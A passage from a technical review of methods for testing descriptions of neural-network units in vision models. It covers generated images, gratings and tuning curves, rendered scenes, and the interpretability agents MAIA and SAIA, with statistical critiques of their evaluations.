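For the television unit, a researcher could run several searches from different starting points and ask someone who doesn't know the current label to describe what recurs in the images, perhaps as "people on television". The researcher could then keep that description fixed and use a different generator to make new pictures of people on television, landscapes on television, and people in ordinary rooms. If the people in ordinary rooms also excite the unit, it responds to people as well as screens. If they don't, but people on television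 excite it more than landscapes on television, it responds to the combination of people and screens.

In a simple test of this kind, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most important visual cue from DEXTER's report for each of the 30 classes, added it to the prompt "a picture of a" plus the class name, and generated 100 new pictures per class. The average share that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% (95% confidence interval for the increase: 7 to 25 points). It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The largest fall, 17 points, was for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing.

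Some of the increase may have come from Stable Diffusion drawing the right object more often when the prompt included the cue. The share rose from 6% to 57% for "space bar" and from 0% to 79% for "hockey puck", and the bare names may have produced pictures of the wrong object. Checking each picture for the object, or generating the cue without the object, would separate this effect from the classifier's use of the cue. The search and the test also used the same generator, as in LINE's original evaluation.

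Photographs provide a more independent test. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to search for images on which a CLIP-based classifier was confident of a class and another classifier was not. They found stone bridges that the CLIP classifier called "steel arch bridge" and spoons on wooden tables that it called "wooden spoon". They then looked for similar pictures in LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, and found many that the classifier got wrong in the same way. For a third error, a bar in outer space classified as "space bar", they found only a few matching images.

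The same procedure works for a unit. If photographs of people on television activate it, the old description was incomplete. If they don't, the search may have found something specific to generated images. Photographs can also be used to measure how much the omission matters. If the unit fires on 500 photographs in a collection, and 15 of them show people on television that the old description missed, adding people on television to the description raises its coverage by three percentage points. The CLIP classifier labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges, so the bridge error was common enough to matter.

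A search that finds nothing outside the description is weaker evidence than one that finds something. DiG-IN shows one concept per unit and starts from objects in the top-activating images, so it can easily produce only images that the description already covers. Starting from objects in photographs that moderately activate the unit, or penalising similarity between the results, makes the search more likely to find a second concept.

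## Rendered scenes and parametric stimuli

In a drawn or rendered image, a researcher can tilt a bow tie by exactly 20 degrees, whereas an image generator prompted for that angle may produce a different one.

A parametric stimulus is an image that a formula draws from a few numbers, such as a line with a chosen angle, length and width. Rendering similarly produces an image of a 3D scene from chosen values. Both methods allow a full factorial design, with one image for every combination of values. For example, three objects, eight viewing angles and five light directions make 120 images. Each object appears from every angle in every light, so neither angle nor light is correlated with the object. In generated pictures, by contrast, collars tend to appear with bow ties.

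### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one controlled property of the image, such as orientation. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long shown animals spots, moving bars and striped patterns. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) explains that a flat curve means the neuron's response is invariant to the property, and a peak means the neuron is selective for the value there.

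Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured orientation tuning in vision transformers. They used gratings, which are patches of stripes that fade out towards the edge. With $x$ and $y$ measured from the centre of the patch, the pattern is

$$G(x,y) = \cos(2\pi f x_\theta + \phi)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_\theta = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$$

Here $\theta$ turns the stripes, $f$ sets how closely they are spaced, $\phi$ shifts them sideways and $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch. Crossing 36 orientations, four shifts and five spacings gives 720 images. For each unit, the program combines the responses to the four shifts and keeps the spacing at which the unit is most selective. This leaves one activation $r_k$ for each orientation $\theta_k$. The program subtracts the lowest of these from all of them to get $\tilde r_k$, and then calculates an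 orientation selectivity index:

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r_k}$$

The index treats each activation as an arrow pointing at twice the angle of the stripes. Doubling the angle gives stripes turned by 180 degrees the same direction, since they look the same, and makes perpendicular orientations point in opposite directions, so equal responses to them cancel. Suppose a unit's activations at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.6. The two arrows of length 0.4 cancel, leaving the arrow of length 0.8 for 90 degrees, so the index is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. A unit that responded only at 90 degrees would score 1.

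Because of the subtraction, the index doesn't measure how strongly orientation affects the unit's activation overall. Activations of 10.2, 10.6, 11.0 and 10.6 also give an index of 0.5, although turning the stripes changes the activation by only 8%. The index is therefore easier to interpret alongside the size of the change.

Mohan and colleagues also tested whether each index could have arisen by chance. They shuffled the orientation labels many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted a unit as selective if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles gave an index as high. They used the best of the five spacings for the shuffled data too, so that this choice could not inflate the result. A unit with a tiny but smooth response to orientation can still pass this test.

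Selective autoencoder features were most common in early layers. Turning the stripes 15 to 40 degrees from the preferred angle typically halved their response above baseline, which is about as sharp as tuning in V1. How far into the network the selectivity lasted depended more on the training method than on the model's size. However, Mohan and colleagues separated the effects of training data and training method only within one family of models. The autoencoders were also trained on photographs, so their features may represent gratings less reliably.

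How researchers reduce a grid of responses to an orientation curve can change which orientation a unit appears to prefer. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which applies gratings to models of the mouse visual cortex, averages over all spacings instead of choosing the best one. For a unit that prefers vertical stripes when they are wide and horizontal stripes when they are narrow, the averaged curve may be flat and the curve at the best spacing shows only one preference, whereas a plot of the whole grid shows both.

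A test of an existing description should also leave the model unchanged. *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (2025) fine-tuned a transformer on drawn lines of different angles, lengths, widths and colours before studying its selectivity, so the fine-tuning may have produced some of that selectivity.

### Telling an object from a view

Suppose the top-activating images for three units all show cars from the side. A researcher renders a car, a dog and a chair from the front, side and back, and scales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. Each cell of the table gives the activations for the front, side and back views.

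| Object | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.9 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 1.0 / 0.1 | 0 / 1.0 / 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Chair | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, give simple indices for such a grid. Let $a_{ij}$ be the activation for object $i$ from view $j$, and let $i^*$ be the object with the highest average activation. If $\hat a$ is the average for that object and $\bar a$ is the average for all the others, the unit's selectivity for objects and its invariance to view are

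$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right)$$

Swapping objects and views gives the selectivity for views and the invariance to objects.

| Index | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for objects | 0.80 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Invariance to view | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Selectivity for views | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Invariance to objects | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |

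Unit A averages 0.9 for cars and 0.1 for the other objects, so its selectivity is 0.8. Its activation for cars varies by only 0.2 between views. "Car" is a good description of unit A, and "side view" is a good description of unit B. Unit C responds only to a car seen from the side, so it has perfect selectivity for both objects and views but zero invariance.

The two indices therefore need to be read together. Invariance alone can mislead too, since a unit that never responds is perfectly invariant. Scaling each unit by its own minimum and maximum activation also hides how strongly it responds, so a nearly inactive unit could produce the same grid as unit A.

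Madan and colleagues used the indices to study what networks learn from incomplete data. They rendered 15,000 street scenes with five car models, divided the viewing angles into five ranges, and trained networks to classify both the car model and the range. They trained each network on only some of the 25 combinations, keeping the total number of images the same. Networks trained on more combinations did better on combinations left out of training, and the units in their final convolutional layer became more specialised. They measured a unit's specialisation as $\sqrt{SI}$, using the property for which the unit was more selective.

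The two improvements occurred together, but the experiment did not test whether one caused the other. It suggests that a description such as "Ford Thunderbird" could hold for the views of that car in the network's training set and fail for other views. A rendered grid would reveal this failure, but photographs with the same gaps as the training set would not.

### Separating the effects of several properties

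Five years earlier, Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, had used rendered images to measure how much of a network's response depends on each property. For one unit and two properties, object $o$ and view $v$, their method splits the activation into four parts:

$$a(o,v) = m + A_o + B_v + \Delta_{ov}$$

Here $m$ is the average over the grid, $A_o$ is the average for object $o$ minus $m$, and $B_v$ is the average for view $v$ minus $m$. The residual $\Delta_{ov}$ is what remains. In a full factorial design these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the activation.

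In the grid above, the object accounts for 97% of unit A's variance, the view for 2% and the residual for 1%. For unit B, the object accounts for 2%, the view for 97% and the residual for 1%. For unit C, the object and the view account for 25% each and the residual for 50%. A large residual means that the unit responds to particular combinations of object and view, as an "and" unit does.

Aubry and Russell applied this to whole layers of three networks, using 2,896 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. They varied the rotation, position and size of each object in separate experiments. They then repeated the analysis on ETH-80, which contains photographs of 80 objects from 41 angles. These photographs vary each object's rotation but not its position or size. The table gives shares of variance in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. "Object" in the table means which individual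 chair or car the image shows.

| Layer | Renders: view | Renders: object | Renders: residual | Photographs: view | Photographs: object | Photographs: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional stage | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% | 35.4% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| First fully connected layer | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 30.2% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| Second fully connected layer | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 40.0% |

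In both the renders and the photographs, later layers depend less on the view and more on the object. The change is much smaller in the photographs, so the renders predicted the direction of the trend better than its size. The two sets also contain different kinds of objects, which may explain part of the difference.

A layer that depends little on view on average may still contain some strongly view-selective units. A layer can also represent a property that no single unit represents clearly. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) used controlled camera positions to study eight vision models and found that each represents viewing direction as a plane shared across scenes. This plane is a pattern across many units, none of which needs a tuning curve with a clear peak.

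### Shapes from monkey experiments

Neuroscientists had already developed sets of drawn shapes for testing neurons in V4, and the same shapes can be used to test networks. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, took 51 closed shapes from an earlier study of monkeys, rotated each to as many as eight angles, and showed the resulting 362 images to 22,096 units of AlexNet.

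They fitted each unit with a model from the same research. Every point $j$ on a shape's outline has a curvature $c_j$, from −1 for a sharp notch to 1 for a sharp tip, and an angular position $\alpha_j$ around the shape's centre. The model predicts the response as

$$R = k\,\max_j \left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_j-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\alpha_j-\mu_\alpha)^2}{2\sigma_\alpha^2}\right)\right]$$

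The two factors are bell-shaped tuning curves for curvature and position, and the response depends on the point on the outline that best fits both. For one unit in the second layer, the best fit was a sharp tip at the upper left. Its predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.78, about as high as for the best V4 neurons. Training mattered, since only about 14% of units in an untrained network had a correlation above 0.5.

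Pospisil and colleagues then moved the shapes across the image. When the shapes were 13 pixels to the left of the centre, the second-layer unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum. But its responses there had almost no correlation with its responses at the centre, so it was responding to different shapes. A test that recorded only the average activation would have missed this. Their index of translation invariance compares the whole pattern of responses. If $p_i$ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position $i$,

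$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}$$

The index is 1 if the unit has the same preferences at every position, even if it responds more weakly at some of them. It was 0.70 for the second-layer unit and about 0.9 for the best-fitting unit in the seventh layer.

Among 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the ones that most excited the second-layer unit contained lines at one angle. The drawn shapes with a tip at the upper left had excited it because they have long edges at that angle. Describing the unit as responding to a "sharp tip at the upper left of an object" would therefore have been misleading, even though the model described its responses to closed shapes well. Some units in the middle layers responded to the edges of objects in photographs, including one that responded to upward-pointing tips such as wolves' ears and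 church steeples.

Compared with photographs, the shapes also activated units less strongly in later layers. For the ten best-fitting units in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the activation of the best shape in layers two to four, four to five times as much in layers six and seven, and more than eight times as much in the output layer. Shape probably explains only part of what the later units respond to. The method also gives no information about what the 13% of units that did not respond to any of the shapes prefer.

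### Drawn curves and their near-misses

Simple drawings can excite some units very strongly. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one layer of Inception V1 that seemed to detect curves, each at a different orientation. They drew curves of many orientations and radii and plotted the activations as a heat map, in effect a two-dimensional tuning curve. The best drawings raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

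The units tolerated a wide range of radii and responded weakly even to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with the right orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles from pairs of straight lines as near-miss images. The units responded most to the angles that most resembled their preferred curve. The researchers then drew shapes that changed gradually from sharp angles to smooth curves, and the strongest activation rose at every step. This supports the description "curve" better than a single comparison would, because activation follows the property through intermediate values. Other drawings showed that colour and filling made little difference.

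The heat maps also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve sampled every ten degrees could miss these shifts, so repeating part of the grid with finer steps is worthwhile.

Measuring how much of a unit's activation a description accounts for still requires photographs. Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 photographs spanning one unit's full range of activation, without seeing the activations. Those with clear or imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the unit's total activation. The true figure is probably higher, because he missed faint curves in some of the others.

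Drawings alone would have led to the wrong description of one unit in the next layer. It appeared to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs showed that it responded to the round tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

Drawn stimuli are also useful for comparing two units, since both can process the same grid. The follow-up study *Curve Circuits* (2021) used drawn curves to show that its hand-built curve detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

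### Toolkits for rendering scenes

Rendering used to require a separate program for each experiment. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) introduced a general tool in *3DB*. Researchers choose 3D objects, backgrounds and "controls", such as rotation, zoom or surface texture, and the tool renders the combinations and records a vision model's output. Leclerc and colleagues tested the predictions of a ResNet18 classifier, but a researcher could record a hidden unit's activation on the same images.

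In one experiment, Leclerc and colleagues investigated why the classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. They suspected that it relied partly on the coffee, since mugs in ImageNet often contain some. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of the views, and the classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. The test took one person less than a day. The same images could show whether a unit labelled "mug" responds to the mug or to its contents.

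Leclerc and colleagues also checked their renders against photographs. They built a 3D copy of a real room, rendered objects in it, and chose five scenes per object that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated each scene in the real room, lining up the object with a phone app that laid the render over the camera's view. The classifier was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Because the classifier got half of the chosen renders wrong, chance agreement would have been about 50%.

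Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill. The test also favoured rendering, since the researchers had modelled the room and adjusted the objects' surfaces to match the real ones. It compared only whether the classifier's answers were right or wrong, and a unit's activation could differ considerably between a render and a photograph without changing the answer.

*PUG* (2023), a collection of datasets from Meta, uses a video-game engine to render more realistic images. Its animal dataset contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be responsible. Rendering the animal dataset took about an hour on 64 graphics processors.

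Designs that include every combination of properties quickly become too large. PUG's ImageNet dataset has 724 objects, 64 backgrounds, seven sizes, nine textures, 18 camera angles, 18 object angles and seven light levels. Combining them all would produce about 6.6 billion images, which would take one processor about 210 years to render at one second per image. The dataset therefore changes one property at a time and contains 88,328 images. These are enough to plot a tuning curve for each property, but they can't reveal a unit that responds only when two properties change together. For a single unit, a small grid covering every combination of the two or three most relevant properties is usually a better choice.

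*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these tools, which has 2,618 3D objects from 560 ImageNet classes. It renders images on request, and users can continuously vary the camera's direction, distance and roll, the light's direction and strength, and the background's colour. Galella and colleagues found that camera distance and elevation caused most recognition failures in the 20 classifiers they tested. They suggest regressing a network's internal activations on these settings, which would estimate each setting's effect on a unit without rendering every combination.

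### Costs and suitable descriptions

Rendered scenes require a 3D model of each object, which someone has to make or buy. MAPS covers more than 80% of ImageNet's classes of furniture, vehicles and musical instruments but only about 13% of its mammals, including five of the 118 dog breeds. It has a median of four objects per class, so a result for "teapot" may depend on a few particular teapots.

Classifiers also recognise some renders less reliably than photographs. Leclerc and colleagues' classifier recognised a rendered baseball on a plain white background every time, compared with 66% of ImageNet's baseball photographs. On the same background, it recognised a rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% of the bowl photographs. If a "bowl" unit stayed inactive on that render, the 3D model might be the cause. Galella and colleagues checked for such problems by searching for camera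 and light settings under which a classifier recognised each object. ResNet-50 recognised 99.5% of the objects, but one successful image per object was enough, so a typical render may still be hard to recognise.

The method works best when a description names a property that has a scale.

| Description | What to vary | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stripes | Orientation and spacing | Good, and drawings are enough |
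| Curve opening upwards | Orientation and radius | Good, and drawings are enough |
| Red | Hue, crossed with brightness and shape | Good |
| White areas | Brightness and size of a patch | Good, although generators draw this badly |
| Car seen from the side | Object and camera angle | Good if there are several 3D cars |
| Golden retriever | Breed, which has no natural scale | Poor without models of many breeds |
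| Shiny metal | Reflectance | Uncertain, because metal is hard to render realistically |
| Messy kitchen | Many objects and their arrangement | Poor |
| Celebration | Nothing that a few numbers can set | Unsuitable |

Many descriptions combine both kinds of property. For "golden retriever lying down", a researcher can test whether the unit responds to the pose with just one good 3D model of a dog, moving it from standing to lying in small steps. Testing whether the breed matters requires dogs of other breeds in the same poses, and the researcher may have to use generated images or photographs for these.

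## Agents that design and run the tests

In the tests described so far, a researcher or a fixed program decides which images to make. For example, someone has to suspect that a "bow tie" unit responds to collars before testing it on a bow tie without a collar. In an interpretability agent, a language model makes these decisions. It proposes explanations, writes code that generates images and measures the unit's responses, and uses the results to choose the next experiment.

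Rott Shaham and colleagues built MAIA, the first agent of this kind that works with images. In 2023, some of the same researchers had introduced an agent that could probe systems only through text.

### The tools MAIA uses

MAIA combines GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, with a library of Python functions and written instructions. At each step the model writes a short program. A Python interpreter runs it and returns the images and activations, which the model reads before writing the next program.

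| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Measure | The unit's highest activation in each image, and a copy of the image with the active region highlighted |
| Fetch photographs | The 15 top-activating ImageNet images and their activations |
| Generate | One Stable Diffusion 1.5 picture for each prompt |
| Edit | A generated picture and a version edited by InstructPix2Pix |
| Describe or summarise | Text from a second copy of GPT-4V |
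| Log | A record of images and activations for use in later steps |

According to the library's documentation, the editing function generates a picture from a prompt and then edits it. Both versions are therefore synthetic, and comparing them doesn't directly show how the unit responds to a change in a photograph. The second copy of GPT-4V receives the pictures but not the earlier experiments, so the current hypothesis can't bias its descriptions.

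### A unit from first hypotheses to final label

The bow-tie unit shows how a run proceeds. The table arranges experiments like MAIA's into a complete run, with invented activations.

| Step | Images and activations | Remaining hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch photographs | People in formal dress, chins and necks: 7.8 to 9.1 | Expressions, chins, neckties |
| Generate | Smiling face 0.9, close-up of a chin 1.2, man in a necktie 4.1 | Something worn at the neck |
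| Generate | Bow tie on a man 8.4, on a child 8.0, on a dog 7.6 | Bow ties on any wearer |
| Edit | Face with an open collar 1.0, same face with a bow tie 7.2 | Bow ties |

MAIA ends a run with a longer description and a short label, here "bow ties". If it finds several unrelated concepts, it joins them with "or".

The dog is a useful choice because it has no shirt collar or human chin. But this run has no picture of the dog without the tie, so the unit might respond to dogs themselves. The necktie's 4.1 is also hard to interpret because the run has only one necktie picture. The unit might respond weakly to all neckwear, or something else in that picture might have excited it. Ten necktie pictures would help to separate these explanations.

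### Comparing descriptions on a shared set of prompts

CoSy makes a separate set of images for each description. Rott Shaham and colleagues instead compared MAIA with MILAN and with human experts on a shared pool of prompts for each unit. The conference version of their paper, Rott Shaham and colleagues, gives the steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each of the three descriptions and writes seven prompts for images that should excite the unit and seven for unrelated, neutral images. This gives 42 prompts.
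2. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts from the whole pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
3. DALL-E 3, an image generator, draws the pictures, and the program averages the unit's activation over each set of seven.

Sharing the pool can reveal descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to trains or dogs and one method finds only trains. If another method found the dogs, the pool contains prompts about dogs, and the selector may pick these as neutral images when testing "trains". The unit's high activations on those images then count against that description. But if all three methods miss the dogs, the pool probably contains no dog prompts, so the test can rank the descriptions but can't show whether the best one is complete.

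The test covered 100 units from each of three models. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the units, using MAIA's tools and instructions. They took a median of seven interactions per unit, and up to 39 for the hardest. The table, from Rott Shaham and colleagues, gives average activations for some of the layers, first on the positive images and then on the neutral ones.

| Model and layer | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
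|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first convolution | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
| ResNet-152, third block | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| ResNet-152, fourth block | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| DINO, ninth layer | 3.50 / −1.15 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 8.64 / −1.06 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, fourth block | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

MAIA's lead over MILAN comes mostly from late layers. On ResNet-152, the average activation on positive images was 3.50 for MAIA and 2.99 for MILAN. Nearly all of that gap comes from the fourth block, where units respond to objects, which are easy to name in a prompt. In the third block, experts did much better than either method, though they described only about six units there.

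### Units with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also made 85 simulated units with built-in selectivity. Each one combines Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, with SAM, which outlines them. A simulated unit for "stripes" outputs Grounding DINO's confidence that the image contains stripes. Some units respond to one concept, some to either of two (trains or instruments), and some to one concept only when another is present (a dog with a leash). MAIA investigates them with the same tools it uses on real units.

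Paid judges then saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the concept better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%.

The 53% doesn't show that MAIA is better than people. Experts described a quarter of the simulated units, or about 21, and ten judges made each comparison, which gives roughly 210 judgments. The standard error is therefore at least 3 percentage points, and the result is compatible with no preference. The published margin of error of 0.1 points is much too narrow for so few judgments. Experts also beat MILAN by a wider margin than MAIA did, although the two comparisons covered different sets of units.

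Simulated units are simpler than real ones in several ways. The detector can find only concepts described in text, so no simulated unit responds to edges or to the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share. An "or" unit averages its two confidences when both concepts are present, so adding the second concept to an image can lower the activation. The detector also makes mistakes on synthetic images, and these may differ from a real unit's mistakes.

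### How much the experiments add

Rott Shaham and colleagues removed tools from MAIA to see which ones mattered. Its descriptions predicted activations less well on average when it lacked either image generation or the top-activating photographs. The table gives positive and neutral activations for three image sources, on the quarter of the units that experts had described.

| Model | Photographs only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
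|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

On ResNet-152, experiments with Stable Diffusion did barely better than photographs alone. DALL-E 3 helped on ResNet-152 and CLIP but not on DINO. The conference version also used DALL-E 3 to make the test images. If the ablations did too, the agent may have gained partly from using the same generator in its experiments as in its test, as LINE did.

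A second experiment gives better evidence that the agent's own tests matter. It used Spawrious, whose test images mix up the usual pairings of dog breed and background. Rott Shaham and colleagues selected 50 informative units from a classifier and had MAIA keep those that responded to one breed on any background. They then trained a simple classifier on those units.

| Units used | Number | Accuracy on the new backgrounds |
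|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 512 | 73.1% |
| All selected units | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice | 22 | 70.5% |
| Chosen by GPT-4V from top-activating images | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen with MILAN | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

MAIA and the GPT-4V baseline used the same language model, but only MAIA could run experiments, so the 14.7-point gap between them is probably due to the experiments. The gap is this large partly because top-activating images in this dataset can't separate breed from background. Accuracy was measured on a separate test set, not on images made to fit MAIA's descriptions, so it is harder to inflate.

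Spawrious pictures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA generated its test images with version 1.5, so the units had learned from almost the same kind of image that MAIA used to test them. Rott Shaham and colleagues also gave the agent a list of the backgrounds in the training set and told it to avoid close-ups and people. When an agent tests units trained on photographs, its generated images don't match the training data this closely.

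### Where MAIA goes wrong

MAIA's image editor and generator make mistakes that can mislead the agent, such as removing the wrong object or failing to produce "a flagpole without a flag". Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore tell MAIA to request replacements rather than removals, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, but this reduces the failures without eliminating them. If MAIA misses a failed edit and records the intended one, it bases its conclusion on a change that the image doesn't show.

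Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for a favoured explanation and neglect evidence against it. In one run, for example, MAIA generated an underwater picture that excited the unit more than any of the photographs. It then stopped and gave the unit a label specific to that picture, without trying other scenes.

MAIA's instructions may encourage this, because they allow the model to revise its hypotheses only when new images activate the unit more strongly than earlier ones. That rule suits a search for the strongest image, but a test of a description also needs low activations. In the bow-tie run, no generated picture exceeds the best photograph, so a model that followed the rule strictly would keep faces and chins as hypotheses even after both had failed.

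Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose a unit's activation on generated underwater scenes averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of what else the scenes contain. The highest activation among 20 images will average about 6.9. If that image shows a turtle, "turtles underwater" looks like a better description than "underwater scenes". Ten more images of underwater turtles would average about 5, but an agent that treats the single best image as its result won't generate them.

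Ji and colleagues argue that methods such as MAIA ignore the possibility that a unit has no well-defined function. MAIA's instructions for describing a unit do call for a label at the end of every run. SIEVE drops units with no clear preference before it proposes anything, and an agent could have the option to report that it found no adequate description.

### SAIA's self-evaluation loop

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extends MAIA with an agent, SAIA, that tests its own conclusions. SAIA studies a whole model's score for an object instead of a hidden unit, though the same method could be used on a hidden unit. For example, it might find that a model's confidence that a picture shows a vase depends on the vase containing flowers.

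SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works in rounds:

1. The agent generates and edits images, measures the model's scores, and reaches a conclusion, as MAIA does.
2. A separate copy of the language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include the object, but the second ten lack the proposed attribute.
3. An image generator draws the pictures, and the model under study scores them.
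4. If the two average scores are far enough apart, the run ends. Otherwise the agent receives these images and the ten highest-scoring photographs, along with all their scores, and starts another round.

The low-scoring images are near misses, since a vase without flowers differs from a vase with flowers mainly in the attribute being tested. MAIA's neutral images, such as a red bus for a unit that responds to masks, are easier to tell apart from the images that activate the unit. At the start of each new round, the instructions present the old conclusion as the hypothesis of "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more likely to reject it. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and none goes past ten.

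### The 130 test models

To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 models with a known dependence on an attribute, covering 18 types such as colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model multiplies the output of an object detector by a factor. If $o(x)$ is the detector's score for an image that contains the object, the main text gives the final score as

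$$s(x) = \begin{cases} o(x) & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ \alpha\,o(x) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

The text also states that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger reliance on the attribute, which contradicts the formula. With $o(x) = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, removing the attribute lowers the score only to 0.72, which is a weak reliance. In the results, 0.9 counts as strong and 0.5 as weaker, which would make sense if the factor were $1-\alpha$, because the score would then fall to 0.08.

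An appendix contains evidence for both readings. Accuracy falls slightly for $\alpha$ up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5, which fits $1-\alpha$, but the appendix also describes $\alpha = 1$ as no discount, which fits the formula. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code, because the two readings reverse which extreme of $\alpha$ is strong and which is weak.

### Stopping rule and final score

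Li and colleagues mainly use a predictiveness score. For each description, a program generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then counts how many fall on the predicted side of a threshold. The predictiveness score rose steadily over the rounds and ended higher than the scores of MILAN-style and MAIA-style methods, at both strengths of reliance.

SAIA revises its description until the description does well on a test that is almost the same as the final measure. Like that measure, the test generates ten images of each kind from the description and checks whether their scores separate. Even useless descriptions would seem to improve this way. If each of 20 images has an even chance of matching its prediction, the best of ten descriptions will on average match about 67% of its images, but only 50% of new ones.

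Li and colleagues partly addressed this concern by running ten MAIA-style agents on each model and keeping the description with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA still did better, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts. But each of SAIA's later attempts also used the results of the previous test, feedback that the ten agents didn't have.

A separate preference test is more independent because it uses no generated images. GPT-4 read the true rule and two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from another method, and picked the closer match. At the strong setting, it preferred SAIA in 59% to 62% of trials, depending on the other method, which is modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. Some of the gain in predictiveness may therefore come from wording that produces well-separated images without being closer to the truth. GPT-4 can also miss small but important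 differences, and it may prefer a certain style of description.

### Combinations of attributes

Li and colleagues made ten more models that depend on two attributes. Five need both, such as a bench detector that responds strongly only to wooden benches on a beach. For the other five, either attribute is enough.

| Agent and rule | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA-style, "and" | 20% | 80% | 0% |
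| SAIA, "and" | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| MAIA-style, "or" | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| SAIA, "or" | 60% | 20% | 20% |

With five models of each kind, 80% is four models and 20% is one. The difference on "and" models is large enough to suggest a real effect, but the single success on an "or" model could easily be luck.

The self-evaluation loop can expose a description that includes only one of two conditions the detector requires. Suppose a detector prefers wooden benches on beaches, but the agent concludes that it prefers wooden benches in general. Some of the ten images expected to score high will probably show wooden benches in parks, and these will score low. The failure prompts another round, in which the agent can compare benches in parks with benches on beaches.

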